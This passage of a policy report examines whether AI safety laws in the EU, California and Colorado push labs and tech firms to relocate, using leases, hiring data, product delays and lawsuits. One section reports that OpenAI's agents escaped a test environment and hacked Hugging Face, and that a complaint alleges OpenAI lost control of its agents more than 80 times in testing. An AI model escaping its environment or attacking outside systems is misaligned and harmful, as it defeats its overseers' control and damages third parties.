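Austria went further after the June order, when Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to look into bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the EU. He suggested offering the company legal certainty, market access and capital. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the idea unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration would probably retaliate.

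When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, it stayed in San Francisco and went to court. It took a much larger office in London, but the dispute may have had little to do with that, because OpenAI did the same and had no such dispute. Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* suggests that Anthropic's share sale reached small British investors without a second listing in London. In October Anthropic was also negotiating a second $45 billion computing deal with Nscale, according to Koopman (2026), in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback*. Nscale is British, but the chips it supplies need not be in Britain.

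The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the Pentagon didn't have to show hostile intent. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of defence work but doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out.

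On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, and Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

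Anthropic's decision to stay shows that a lab can stay through severe treatment by its own government, but it doesn't show what a lab would do about a costly rule that it could escape by moving. Moving to London wouldn't have removed the designation, because the law that the appeals court applied covers any supplier, so f was zero in the inequality for when a firm leaves. A foreign headquarters might even have made the Pentagon more suspicious.

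The designation does support the prediction about political will. An administration that did this over two contract clauses would probably try to stop a lab from moving abroad. The courts were also slow. The California judgment came nearly six months after the designation, though an earlier temporary order had given Anthropic some protection.

### Attracting part of a lab

Leicht, who doubted that Europe had the compute or capital to take Anthropic, thought a public offer would harm the company. The administration knows that Anthropic can't realistically leave, so an offer gives the company no extra bargaining power. Anthropic would also have to reject the offer loudly to avoid looking disloyal. Austria's letter, which soon reached the newspapers, is close to the kind of public offer he had advised against.

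His alternative is for allied democracies to attract a "sizeable minority" of the American labs' computing and business. He sees three benefits for the host countries:

- A country with many of the machines that run a lab's models could threaten to switch them off. Even 10% of the world's capacity for running models would be enough to push up prices everywhere, much as a small oil producer can.
- It could enforce contracts for access to the best models, because the lab would have property there to lose.
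- It could tax some of the profits if AI systems replaced workers who now pay income tax.

Leicht suggests that governments achieve this by buying the labs' services, investing public pension money, speeding up permits for power plants and data centres, and offering low corporate taxes. They would also let labs train on copyrighted and personal data at least as freely as in the United States. He thinks Canada and Europe could start, ideally with Britain, as long as they assured the US government that they were investing in American companies and not taking them away.

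The proposal on training data would let a lab do abroad what a stricter copyright or privacy law prevented at home, which is a kind of regulatory arbitrage. It wouldn't work against a safety rule that applies to any lab selling in a market, wherever the lab is based.

Leicht and Redwood Research disagree about how Washington would react to gradual growth abroad. The labs' expansion so far fits Leicht's view better. But he wants the labs' foreign share to be much larger than it is now, and the June order suggests that Washington might give little warning if it changed its mind.

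### What this does to the threat of leaving

Redwood Research concludes that if the president can stop a lab from leaving the country, the lab gains little by threatening to go. Congress could then consider a strict national rule with less fear that labs would leave, especially since a president who signed the rule would have an extra reason to enforce it against a lab that tried to escape.

The same powers don't help California keep a lab, because moving from San Francisco to Austin isn't an export. A president who disliked a state's safety law might even encourage the move. The powers also do little to help Congress stop a lab from expanding abroad. A lab can still say it will hire its next thousand researchers in London, and at present it doesn't need federal permission to do so.

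## What labs did after the EU and California rules

By late November 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost 16 months, and California's SB 53 for almost 11. The table compares where the labs were before and after those rules took effect. It adds Mistral because, as a company based in Paris, it would have the most obvious reason to leave the EU.

| Lab | Early 2024, before the EU adopted the AI Act | September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 | Late 2026 |
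|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco; about 770 staff (November 2023) | San Francisco, with leases for about 800,000 sq ft; Paris and Munich offices announced | San Francisco, with more than 1 million sq ft; larger London office planned |
| Anthropic | San Francisco; about 160 staff (July 2023) | San Francisco; Zurich office added | San Francisco; about 5,000 staff; large new leases there and in New York |
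| Google DeepMind | London | London | London; around 2,000 staff in the UK |
| Meta | Menlo Park; about 67,000 staff | Menlo Park; about 78,000 staff | Menlo Park |
| xAI | San Francisco Bay Area | Palo Alto | Part of SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas |
| Mistral | Paris | Paris; Palo Alto office added | Paris |

OpenAI and Anthropic plainly didn't leave San Francisco. Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral haven't announced a move either, though they publish less about where their AI researchers sit. (Meta's staff figures cover the whole company.)

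xAI is harder to classify. Its new owner, SpaceX, is based in Texas, but a purchase doesn't in itself move any researchers out of Palo Alto. SpaceX had also moved its own headquarters to Texas in 2024, the year before SB 53 became law, according to Mossdorf, in *Missing Link*.

### New offices in San Francisco and New York

OpenAI has kept adding space in San Francisco. It occupied nearly a million square feet by February 2026, according to Commercial Observer's *San Francisco Office Demand Set to Climb 15% in 2026*. KTVU's *SF's Mission Bay boom brings new restaurants, tech companies and rising rents* later reported more than a million, all in one neighbourhood. OpenAI also signed a major lease in Silicon Valley, as Neely (2026) reported in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*. In November, its hardware venture with the former Apple designer Jony Ive took another 115,000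 square feet downtown, according to Maxwell (2026) in *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture*.

Anthropic is expanding both at home and elsewhere. It leased 420,000 square feet in San Francisco in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. In July it leased an entire 466,000-square-foot building in New York, where it previously had 15,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026).

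Anthropic's New York lease gave it nearby customers and recruits, but not a lighter rule. The state's governor had signed the RAISE Act, which is very similar to SB 53, seven months before Anthropic finalised the lease, so the company is unlikely to have chosen New York to escape SB 53.

Anthropic's other new American offices are smaller. Seattle DJC's *Anthropic expands footprint at Dexter Yard* (2026) describes one in Seattle. Another, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, will have 120 desks for a local team of just over 50, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease*.

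The wider office market also shows no sign of an exodus from San Francisco. Tenants leased 11.1 million square feet in the city in 2025, 59% more than the year before. By mid-June 2026 they had leased another 6.4 million, a pace close to the 1996 peak (The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026)). Office vacancy fell from 34.7% to 29.7% in a year, the largest fall in any major American city, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). AI companies accounted for more than half of the city's office leasing in 2026, according to World Journal's *OpenAI神祕團隊 租下金山萬坪辦公室*.

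This expansion doesn't show that companies liked SB 53 or even considered it. Investors were investing heavily in AI, so the labs would have needed more office space under almost any law. Companies also negotiate large leases months in advance, so Anthropic probably planned the one it signed in January 2026 while SB 53 was still a bill.

Comparing cities partly controls for the boom. Since 2019, AI companies have leased over 10 million square feet each in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, compared with 4 million in Manhattan and under 3.7 million in Greater Boston (Banker & Tradesman's *Cambridge Plays Catch-up in AI Office Space Race*). Leasing in New York City is growing quickly from a low base. AI companies leased 415,000 square feet there in the first quarter of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Commercial Observer's *San Francisco’s AI Leasing Leads National Office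 Demand in Q1* (2026).

Job adverts show a similar pattern for the months before SB 53 took effect. California's share of American AI job adverts was 15.7% in 2024, according to Governor Newsom, and 17.2% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's next report. Texas's share fell from 8.8% to 8.1%. Employers posted most of the 2025 adverts before Newsom signed the bill, but they had been able to read drafts of it since early that year.

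### Who signed the EU's code

A company can show that it meets the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025, or it can refuse to sign and prove compliance another way. The European Commission (2025), in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, promised signatories simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face smaller fines.

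*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral as signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice and claimed that it restricts innovation. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. When the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, Kroet (2025) noted that the AI Act's duties would apply whether or not a company signed.

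Google signed the EU code but warned in the same announcement that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to The Decoder. OpenAI called the code a practical way to meet the rules and expand in Europe, two years after Altman had talked about pulling out.

### Products that reached Europeans late

The labs have responded to European law much more often by holding back products than by moving staff. Some of the best-known cases follow.

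| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, US and UK | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023, US and UK | May 2024 | 10 months | None in the launch announcement |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023, US | March 2025 | Almost 18 months | Irish regulator's objection to training on Europeans' posts |
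| OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 4 weeks | Some places required "additional external review" |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | No specific rule |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Withheld from EU developers | Open-ended | "Unpredictable" European regulation |

All of these decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The companies may have been looking ahead to the Act, but when they gave a clear reason, it usually concerned personal data, which the EU had regulated under the GDPR since 2018.

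Europeans lost something in each case, usually for a few months, and a legislator should count that as a drawback of the rules. But the companies weren't engaging in arbitrage, because each gave up its European users for as long as it stayed outside the rule and had to satisfy the regulator to get them back. Meta, for instance, launched its assistant in Europe without having trained it on European users' data.

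Meta's reaction to the EU rules could indirectly push other companies to move. Its licence for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models excluded people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. A French start-up that wanted to build on them could therefore have gained access by moving its main office to London.

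### Research offices just outside the EU

OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in the EU. OpenAI opened its Dublin office in 2023 and later announced offices in Paris and Munich. Anthropic announced offices in the same two cities in November 2025, three months after the EU's new duties began to apply.

Much of the labs' research hiring in Europe has been in London and Zurich, both outside the EU. Anthropic has had a Zurich office since early 2025 and has reportedly rented space there for about 150 people (Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich*). Neither the company nor the landlord's agent has confirmed that Anthropic is the tenant. Anthropic now employs about 20 people in Zurich, out of 5,000 worldwide, according to Blick's *US-Tech-Gigant Anthropic krallt sich Zürcher Prestigebau*.

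Labs don't escape the AI Act by putting researchers in Zurich or London. The Act exempts research and testing on a model until the company puts it on the market, and it then applies wherever the researchers worked, so a team in Zurich gains nothing over a team in Munich. The local supply of researchers explains the choice of Zurich better than a wish to avoid the Act. The city has a leading technical university and one of Google's largest engineering offices outside the United States, and the head of Anthropic's office there, Neil Houlsby, used to work at Google DeepMind.

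### California since September 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Amodei told KQED that the bill would force companies to be open about how they measure and test for catastrophic risks, which "Anthropic actually already does". The law places little extra burden on a company that already does this.

In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document California's law requires. It describes how the company assesses and reduces the risk that its models will help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or escape human control. It also describes how the company protects model weights. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

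In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework's wording required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

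In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. Scott Wiener, the law's author, said that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

In August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) presented this as a reversal. OpenAI had fought an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The company may have wanted to look responsible after an embarrassing summer, but a lab seriously thinking of leaving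 the state would be unlikely to ask it to regulate training.

Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, while continuing to monitor the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

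Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In its response, OpenAI did not threaten to leave. It said that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

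This lawsuit could become a better test than SB 53 of whether safety rules drive labs away, because it concerns how OpenAI trains and tests models, whether or not it ever sells them. A court order that stopped certain tests until OpenAI had better safeguards would come close to an affirmative safety requirement, but only for one company. Moving to Texas now wouldn't end the case. Bonta might have found it harder to sue a lab over its testing if it had always been in Texas, but he could still have sued it for misleading Californian customers.

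The suit also suggests that the industry's economic weight doesn't always protect it. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. (The newspaper puts this at about 90% of the national total, but also at three times what all other states received together, which would be 75%.) Bonta sued OpenAI even though the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

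### How much the labs' staying proves

SB 53 placed little burden on the labs, and they couldn't have avoided it by leaving California. We should therefore have expected them to stay, even if they were quite willing to move for a better reason.

The fact that the labs stayed in California under SB 53 may be only weak evidence of how they would respond to a harsher rule. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the labs would leave if California banned training without prior proof of safety. Suppose she also thinks the chance of their staying under SB 53 was 95% if they would leave over such a ban, and 99% if they wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, learning that they stayed should lower her 50% to 49%.

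She might also have given a 50% chance to a much bolder claim, that any law on frontier models would drive the labs out of the state. If that were true, there was perhaps a 10% chance that the labs would still be there a year later. Learning that they stayed should lower her confidence in the claim from 50% to about 9%.

| Claim | Belief before | Chance of staying if the claim is true | Chance of staying if it is false | Belief after |
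|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labs would leave under a strict location-triggered rule | 50% | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Any frontier law would empty the state | 50% | 10% | 99% | 9% |

Few people made the bolder claim in those words. The Encina study and Chamber of Progress predicted departures because of SB 1047, which never took effect. But industry representatives often talked as if the kind of rule hardly mattered. In January 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce warned that an overly strict ban on chatbots for minors could "easily push the AI industry out of California", according to Insurance Journal. Newsom signed a chatbot law in September, but it is too early to tell whether that warning was right, and the law may be milder than the ban the Chamber of Commerce feared.

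The short time since SB 53 also limits what can be inferred about its effects. Glennon found that the gap in foreign hiring after the American visa cut widened over several years. A lab that decided in January 2026 to put its next research centre in Austin might not have opened it yet. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the labs for only a few months, so a lab that regards the Act as harmless may change its mind after the first large fine.

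Some billionaires also acted quickly recently when leaving California could spare them a tax. Campaigners had proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Mossdorf reports that before anyone had voted on it, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved numerous companies to Nevada and Florida, including the ones that manage their yachts, and the investor Peter Thiel moved Thiel Capital to Miami.

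The tax would have been very expensive for them (at 5%, someone with $100 billion would owe $5 billion), and they could avoid it by leaving before a known date. A family investment company is much easier to move than a research lab, and Google itself stayed in Mountain View. So the case doesn't show that a lab would leave to escape a strict rule triggered by its location, but it is a good reason not to treat the quiet year after SB 53 as proof that nobody in Silicon Valley responds to incentives.

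### Companies that never start

Critics of regulation can accept all of this and still argue that the main loss is the start-ups that founders decide not to create and the models that labs decide not to build. Nobody can observe these losses, but a law could do serious harm by causing them even if no existing company moved.

The best evidence for this comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after that date. It estimated that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

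Those are large effects, but the comparison can overstate the world's loss. If an investor who would have put $10 million into a Berlin company puts it into a Boston one, the gap between the EU and the United States grows by $20 million, while total investment stays the same. Europe loses the $10 million whether it goes to Boston or is never invested. The paper also covers only the GDPR's first months, when lawyers and investors were still working out what the law required.

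For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They also estimated that in the long run the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third. They didn't try to measure what people gained in privacy.

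The GDPR applies to anyone who offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is. These studies therefore support the critics' point that a rule covering every company that serves a market can suppress new products, even though no company can avoid it by relocating.

It's much less clear that frontier AI laws would do the same. The GDPR applied to individual developers working at home, for whom a day with a lawyer was a serious expense. SB 53's heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so someone starting an AI company in San Francisco won't have to meet them for years, if ever. She might still be affected if she builds on a large lab's model and the lab delays its release.

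A strict requirement based on the size of a training run would apply to new companies much sooner. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab both raised billions of dollars before they had much to sell. A company like these might have to prove that a model was safe before earning anything from it, and its investors might prefer a country without that requirement. The critics' reply is therefore a better argument against such a requirement than against current laws.

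California's funding boom doesn't show whether SB 53 reduced investment, because half of the $366 billion was linked to two companies that already existed, and the rest might have been larger without the law. In Europe, LeCun, who had warned that SB 1047 would kill start-ups, left Meta and based his new company, AMI Labs, in Paris. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, seven months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A founder as well known as LeCun can raise money almost anywhere, so a study of the Act would have to compare many young companies on both sides of the Atlantic, as Jia and colleagues did.

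## What technology firms moved when they changed headquarters or legal home

State AI laws are too new to have caused many departures, but companies have long moved their headquarters, usually for other reasons. Those moves show which parts of a company tend to move with its headquarters and which stay.

### Headquarters that left California

The most complete count comes from Bohn, Neumark and colleagues (2025), in *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?*, a study for the Public Policy Institute of California. It found that between 2011 and 2021 the state lost a net 1,250 headquarters, or 2.3% of the more than 53,000 it had. About 83,200 jobs went with them, which was 3.6% of all headquarters jobs. (The institute corrected these figures upwards in July 2026, so older press reports give lower ones.)

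Far more headquarters opened (23,800) or closed (16,500) in California than moved out of the state. But departures rose from about 240 in 2011 to more than 400 in 2021, while arrivals from other states fell from almost 230 to just under 200. By 2021, two headquarters moved out of California for each one that moved in.

Bohn, Neumark and Li explain in a technical appendix that they used yearly records of American business sites from the data firm Dun & Bradstreet. They counted a site as a headquarters if it was listed as the headquarters of another site of the same company, and as having moved if its state changed. The count therefore excludes start-ups with a single office.

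Companies that moved their headquarters kept their other Californian branches, and they didn't cut staff there relative to companies whose headquarters stayed. That is reassuring about a company like Chevron, which has workers at many sites, but less so about OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of their researchers work at the San Francisco headquarters, so the study would count their jobs as headquarters jobs, not branch jobs.

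The headquarters tended to go to states with lighter taxes and rules. On the index used in the study, where a higher score means a lighter burden, California scored 4.27 in 2021, Texas 7.64 and Florida 7.80. But New York, which scored only 4.09, was also a common destination. California's score had hardly changed since 2010, while Texas's had risen from 6.80, so the gap widened as departures increased. House prices could also have driven companies out, because the typical price in California more than doubled in those years and the gap with Texas grew.

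A better-known count relies largely on press reports. *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers* (Vranich and Ohanian, 2021) attributes the departures to taxes, regulation, labour costs and declining quality of life, among other things. The Hoover Institution (2021), which published the paper, reported 265 departures since 2018, including 74 in the first half of 2021.

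Bohn and colleagues checked 30 smaller companies from that list against their own records. Twelve had only one site and six didn't appear at all. The business records show over 400 moves in 2021 alone, so the press had also missed many. A list like this can grow because reporters become more interested in the subject.

### Companies that stay and hire elsewhere

A company can keep its headquarters in California but put its new staff in Texas, which a count of headquarters would miss. Fiscal Reality Check's *California's Anchor Firms Are Hiring. Just Not in California* (2026) measured this using workforce estimates from the data firm Revelio Labs for 23 large listed companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. Thirteen still have their headquarters in California, five left after 2015, and five were never based there.

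| 23 large firms | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the United States | 1.09 million | 1.62 million |
| Staff in California | about 301,000 | about 390,000 |
| California's share | 27.6% | 24.1% |

The firms added 89,000 people in California, about one in six of their new American jobs. If each firm had kept the same share of its American staff in the state as in 2015, they would have employed about 453,000 people there, 62,900 more than they did.

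That is a reasonable measure of expansion elsewhere, as long as the firms would otherwise have grown just as much. To do so, they would have needed to find 152,000 extra people in California instead of 89,000, in some of the country's most expensive housing markets, and some of those jobs might never have existed.

The article then extends the result to the rest of California's information and manufacturing sectors. The sample covers about 33% of the state's information workforce and 11% of its manufacturing workforce. If all other employers in those sectors behaved the same way, the shortfall would be about 234,000 jobs.

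This estimate is much weaker. It counts each missing job at an information company about three times and each one at a manufacturer about nine times. A job that Tesla created in Texas instead of California therefore represents eight more at other manufacturers, such as food processors and clothing makers, many of which have one plant and no plans for a second. Large listed companies are a poor guide to other companies because they often became large by opening sites around the country.

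Fiscal Reality Check describes its estimate as conservative because the sample leaves out companies such as Palantir, which moved away. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been growing quickly in San Francisco, because of a lack of data.

The article uses these figures to argue against a wealth tax, though nearly all of the decline came before anyone proposed the tax. It concedes that a falling share doesn't show what caused it, and attributes most of the decline to housing costs, regulation and offshoring to India. The share fell fastest between 2019 and 2023, when the pandemic made remote work common.

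### Tesla and Oracle

Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021. Elon Musk had already moved to Texas, and Mossdorf traces the company's move to Musk's dispute with California over closing Tesla's Fremont factory during the pandemic. Tesla kept that factory and employed more people in California in 2026 than in 2015. In 2023 it announced a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. But it put its next big American car factory, and much of its AI computing equipment, in Texas.

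Oracle moved its headquarters address to Austin in 2020 but kept a large campus in the Bay Area. It said flexible working had made a large Californian headquarters unnecessary. Its founder, Larry Ellison, moved to Hawaii. Oracle has since announced another move, to Nashville, where it promised 8,500 jobs and Tennessee gave it $65 million, about $7,600 per promised job.

Fiscal Reality Check treats both as examples of a sequence in which the founder leaves, the headquarters follows within 12 to 36 months, and new hiring then shifts to the new state. Its own figures for Meta make the founder look less important than this sequence implies.

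| Company | California's share of US staff, 2015 | 2026 | Headquarters | Founder or chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 57% | 44% | Left in 2021 | Musk left in 2020 |
| Oracle | 25% | 21% | Left in 2020 | Ellison left in 2020 |
| Meta | 59% | 44% | Stayed | Zuckerberg stayed until early 2026 |

Meta's share fell slightly further than Tesla's, although its headquarters and Mark Zuckerberg were in California for almost the whole period. Five years before Oracle moved its headquarters, three-quarters of its American staff already worked outside California. Companies this large seem to spread out whether or not they move their headquarters, so a legislator who watches only for such moves could miss most of the effect of an expensive rule.

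### Palantir and Colorado's AI law

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software and connects it to other companies' language models, moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area in February 2026. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so the move seems at first to support opponents of AI rules.

The evidence that the law caused the move comes from the annual report Palantir filed on the day of the announcement. Complete Colorado's *Palantir’s sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026) quotes a sentence from it saying that the law mirrors parts of the EU's AI Act, and concludes that this "prompted the move". According to The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026), Palantir also warned in the report that complying with such rules might be "difficult, onerous,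 and costly".

Those passages come from the risk section, where a listed company describes almost anything that could hurt its business. In its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), Palantir also warns about European and British data law and California's privacy rules, yet it kept its offices in London and Palo Alto. It had raised the same concern about Colorado in the previous year's report. After that, it was still preparing to move into a new Denver office, according to Colorado Politics' *Palantir moves HQ from Denver to Miami* (2026).

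The company gave no reason for leaving, and there are several other possible reasons. Protesters and vandals had targeted the new Denver office over Palantir's work for the immigration authorities and the Israeli military. In CBS News' *Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries* (2026), a union organiser who had helped with the protests said that no single thing had driven the company away, though she thought both the protests and the law had contributed. The Spokesman-Review's *Palantir is latest tech firm to move headquarters to Miami* reported that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, had registered to vote in Florida in 2024 and opened a Miami office for his investment firm at the end of 2025.

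Moving its headquarters would have been a poor way for Palantir to escape the law, which covered companies that did business in Colorado wherever they were based. Palantir still had an office there.

Palantir's new headquarters was a suite in a shared office building next to a shopping mall in Aventura, about 17 miles north of downtown Miami, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) and Commercial Observer's *Palantir Moves HQ From Denver to Miami* (2026). Palantir (2026) still listed the suite as its main office in its May quarterly report. Its annual report lists principal properties in Denver, Palo Alto, New York, Washington and London, but none in Florida.

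Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, learned of the move from the announcement. He thought up to 600 people in the state worked for Palantir directly or indirectly, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The company had 4,429 full-time employees worldwide and didn't say how many would move to Florida.

The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* (2026) reports a think tank's estimate of the damage if 90 workers left. The figure of 90 is an assumption, not a count of actual departures. The estimate comes to almost $2 million per worker, about twice Palantir's revenue per employee, so it must assume large knock-on losses at other businesses.

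Colorado replaced the law in May with a substantially revised version that takes effect in January 2027. Holland & Knight (2026) attributes the change to months of legal and political pressure, including an executive order from President Trump and a lawsuit by a large AI developer. Palantir's departure may have added to the pressure, even if the company left for other reasons.

### Changing the legal home

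Palantir has had headquarters in three states since 2020 but has been a Delaware corporation throughout. Under its bylaws, a shareholder who accuses the directors of breaching their duties generally has to sue in Delaware, whether its headquarters are in Denver or Aventura.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* says that reincorporating outside Delaware required unanimous shareholder approval until 2022 and has required only a simple majority since. Tesla and SpaceX have moved their legal homes to Texas, while Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square chose Nevada.

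| Company | Headquarters | Legal home |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | California to Texas, 2021 | Delaware to Texas, 2024 |
| Oracle | California to Texas, 2020 | Delaware |
| Palantir | California to Colorado, 2020; Colorado to Florida, 2026 | Delaware |
| Dropbox | California | Delaware to Nevada, 2025 |

Tesla's reincorporation followed a Delaware judge's decision in January 2024 to cancel Musk's pay package, then worth about $56 billion. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025. A 2025 Texas law protects directors by letting listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. At a $1 trillion company that set this limit, a shareholder would need $30 billion of stock to bring such a case.

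This could matter to investors who think a lab's directors have broken promises about safety. It wouldn't change what the lab owes to regulators, customers or employees. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its nonprofit's legal home is Delaware, which gives the state's Attorney General a role in supervising it.

States have a financial interest in these moves. Inference Magazine puts business franchise taxes at about a third of Delaware's revenue, so Delaware could lose a good deal of money if companies moved their legal home elsewhere, even if no software engineers left the state.

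### The billionaire tax

In November 2026 California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets unless voters later reverse it. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who publicly moved out of the state, gave $102 million.

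CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford study that found that billionaires who had left, including Brin, Larry Page and Thiel, had removed about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, from the tax's reach. A 5% tax on that wealth would have raised $27 billion. The study estimated that the tax might raise only $30 billion, while its supporters expected $100 billion, so most of the $70 billion gap must have causes other than these departures.

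Zuckerberg's move is harder to attribute to the tax. Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida* (2026) lists him among the billionaires leaving because of the tax, but Fiscal Reality Check dates his move to February 2026. That was after the tax's 1 January cut-off, so he would still have owed it unless a court rejected that date. He may have been worried about later taxes or had other reasons.

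Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stayed. Mossdorf reports that he accepted whatever tax the state wanted to impose, because Nvidia was in Silicon Valley for the talent.

*California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* (Dolan and Iyer) reports that some technology leaders had threatened to move their businesses as well as their homes if the tax passed. Voters rejected the tax, so the threat was never tested. Moving a business wouldn't have reduced a tax on its owner's wealth, though an owner who had moved to Miami might have wanted an office nearby.

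Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, expanded its Miami office after its founders bought homes there. The office grew from 10,000 to about 45,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Big Tech, big offices* (2026), which cites anonymous sources. At 200 square feet per desk, roughly what Anthropic has in its new Cambridge office, the larger space would hold about 225 people.

If the sequence in Fiscal Reality Check holds for Google, its headquarters will follow its founders between late 2026 and late 2028. The founders can now return to California without paying the tax, though the union behind it has said it will try again in 2028. If they stay in Florida anyway, the tax probably wasn't their only reason for leaving.

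## What happened to research after biotechnology was restricted

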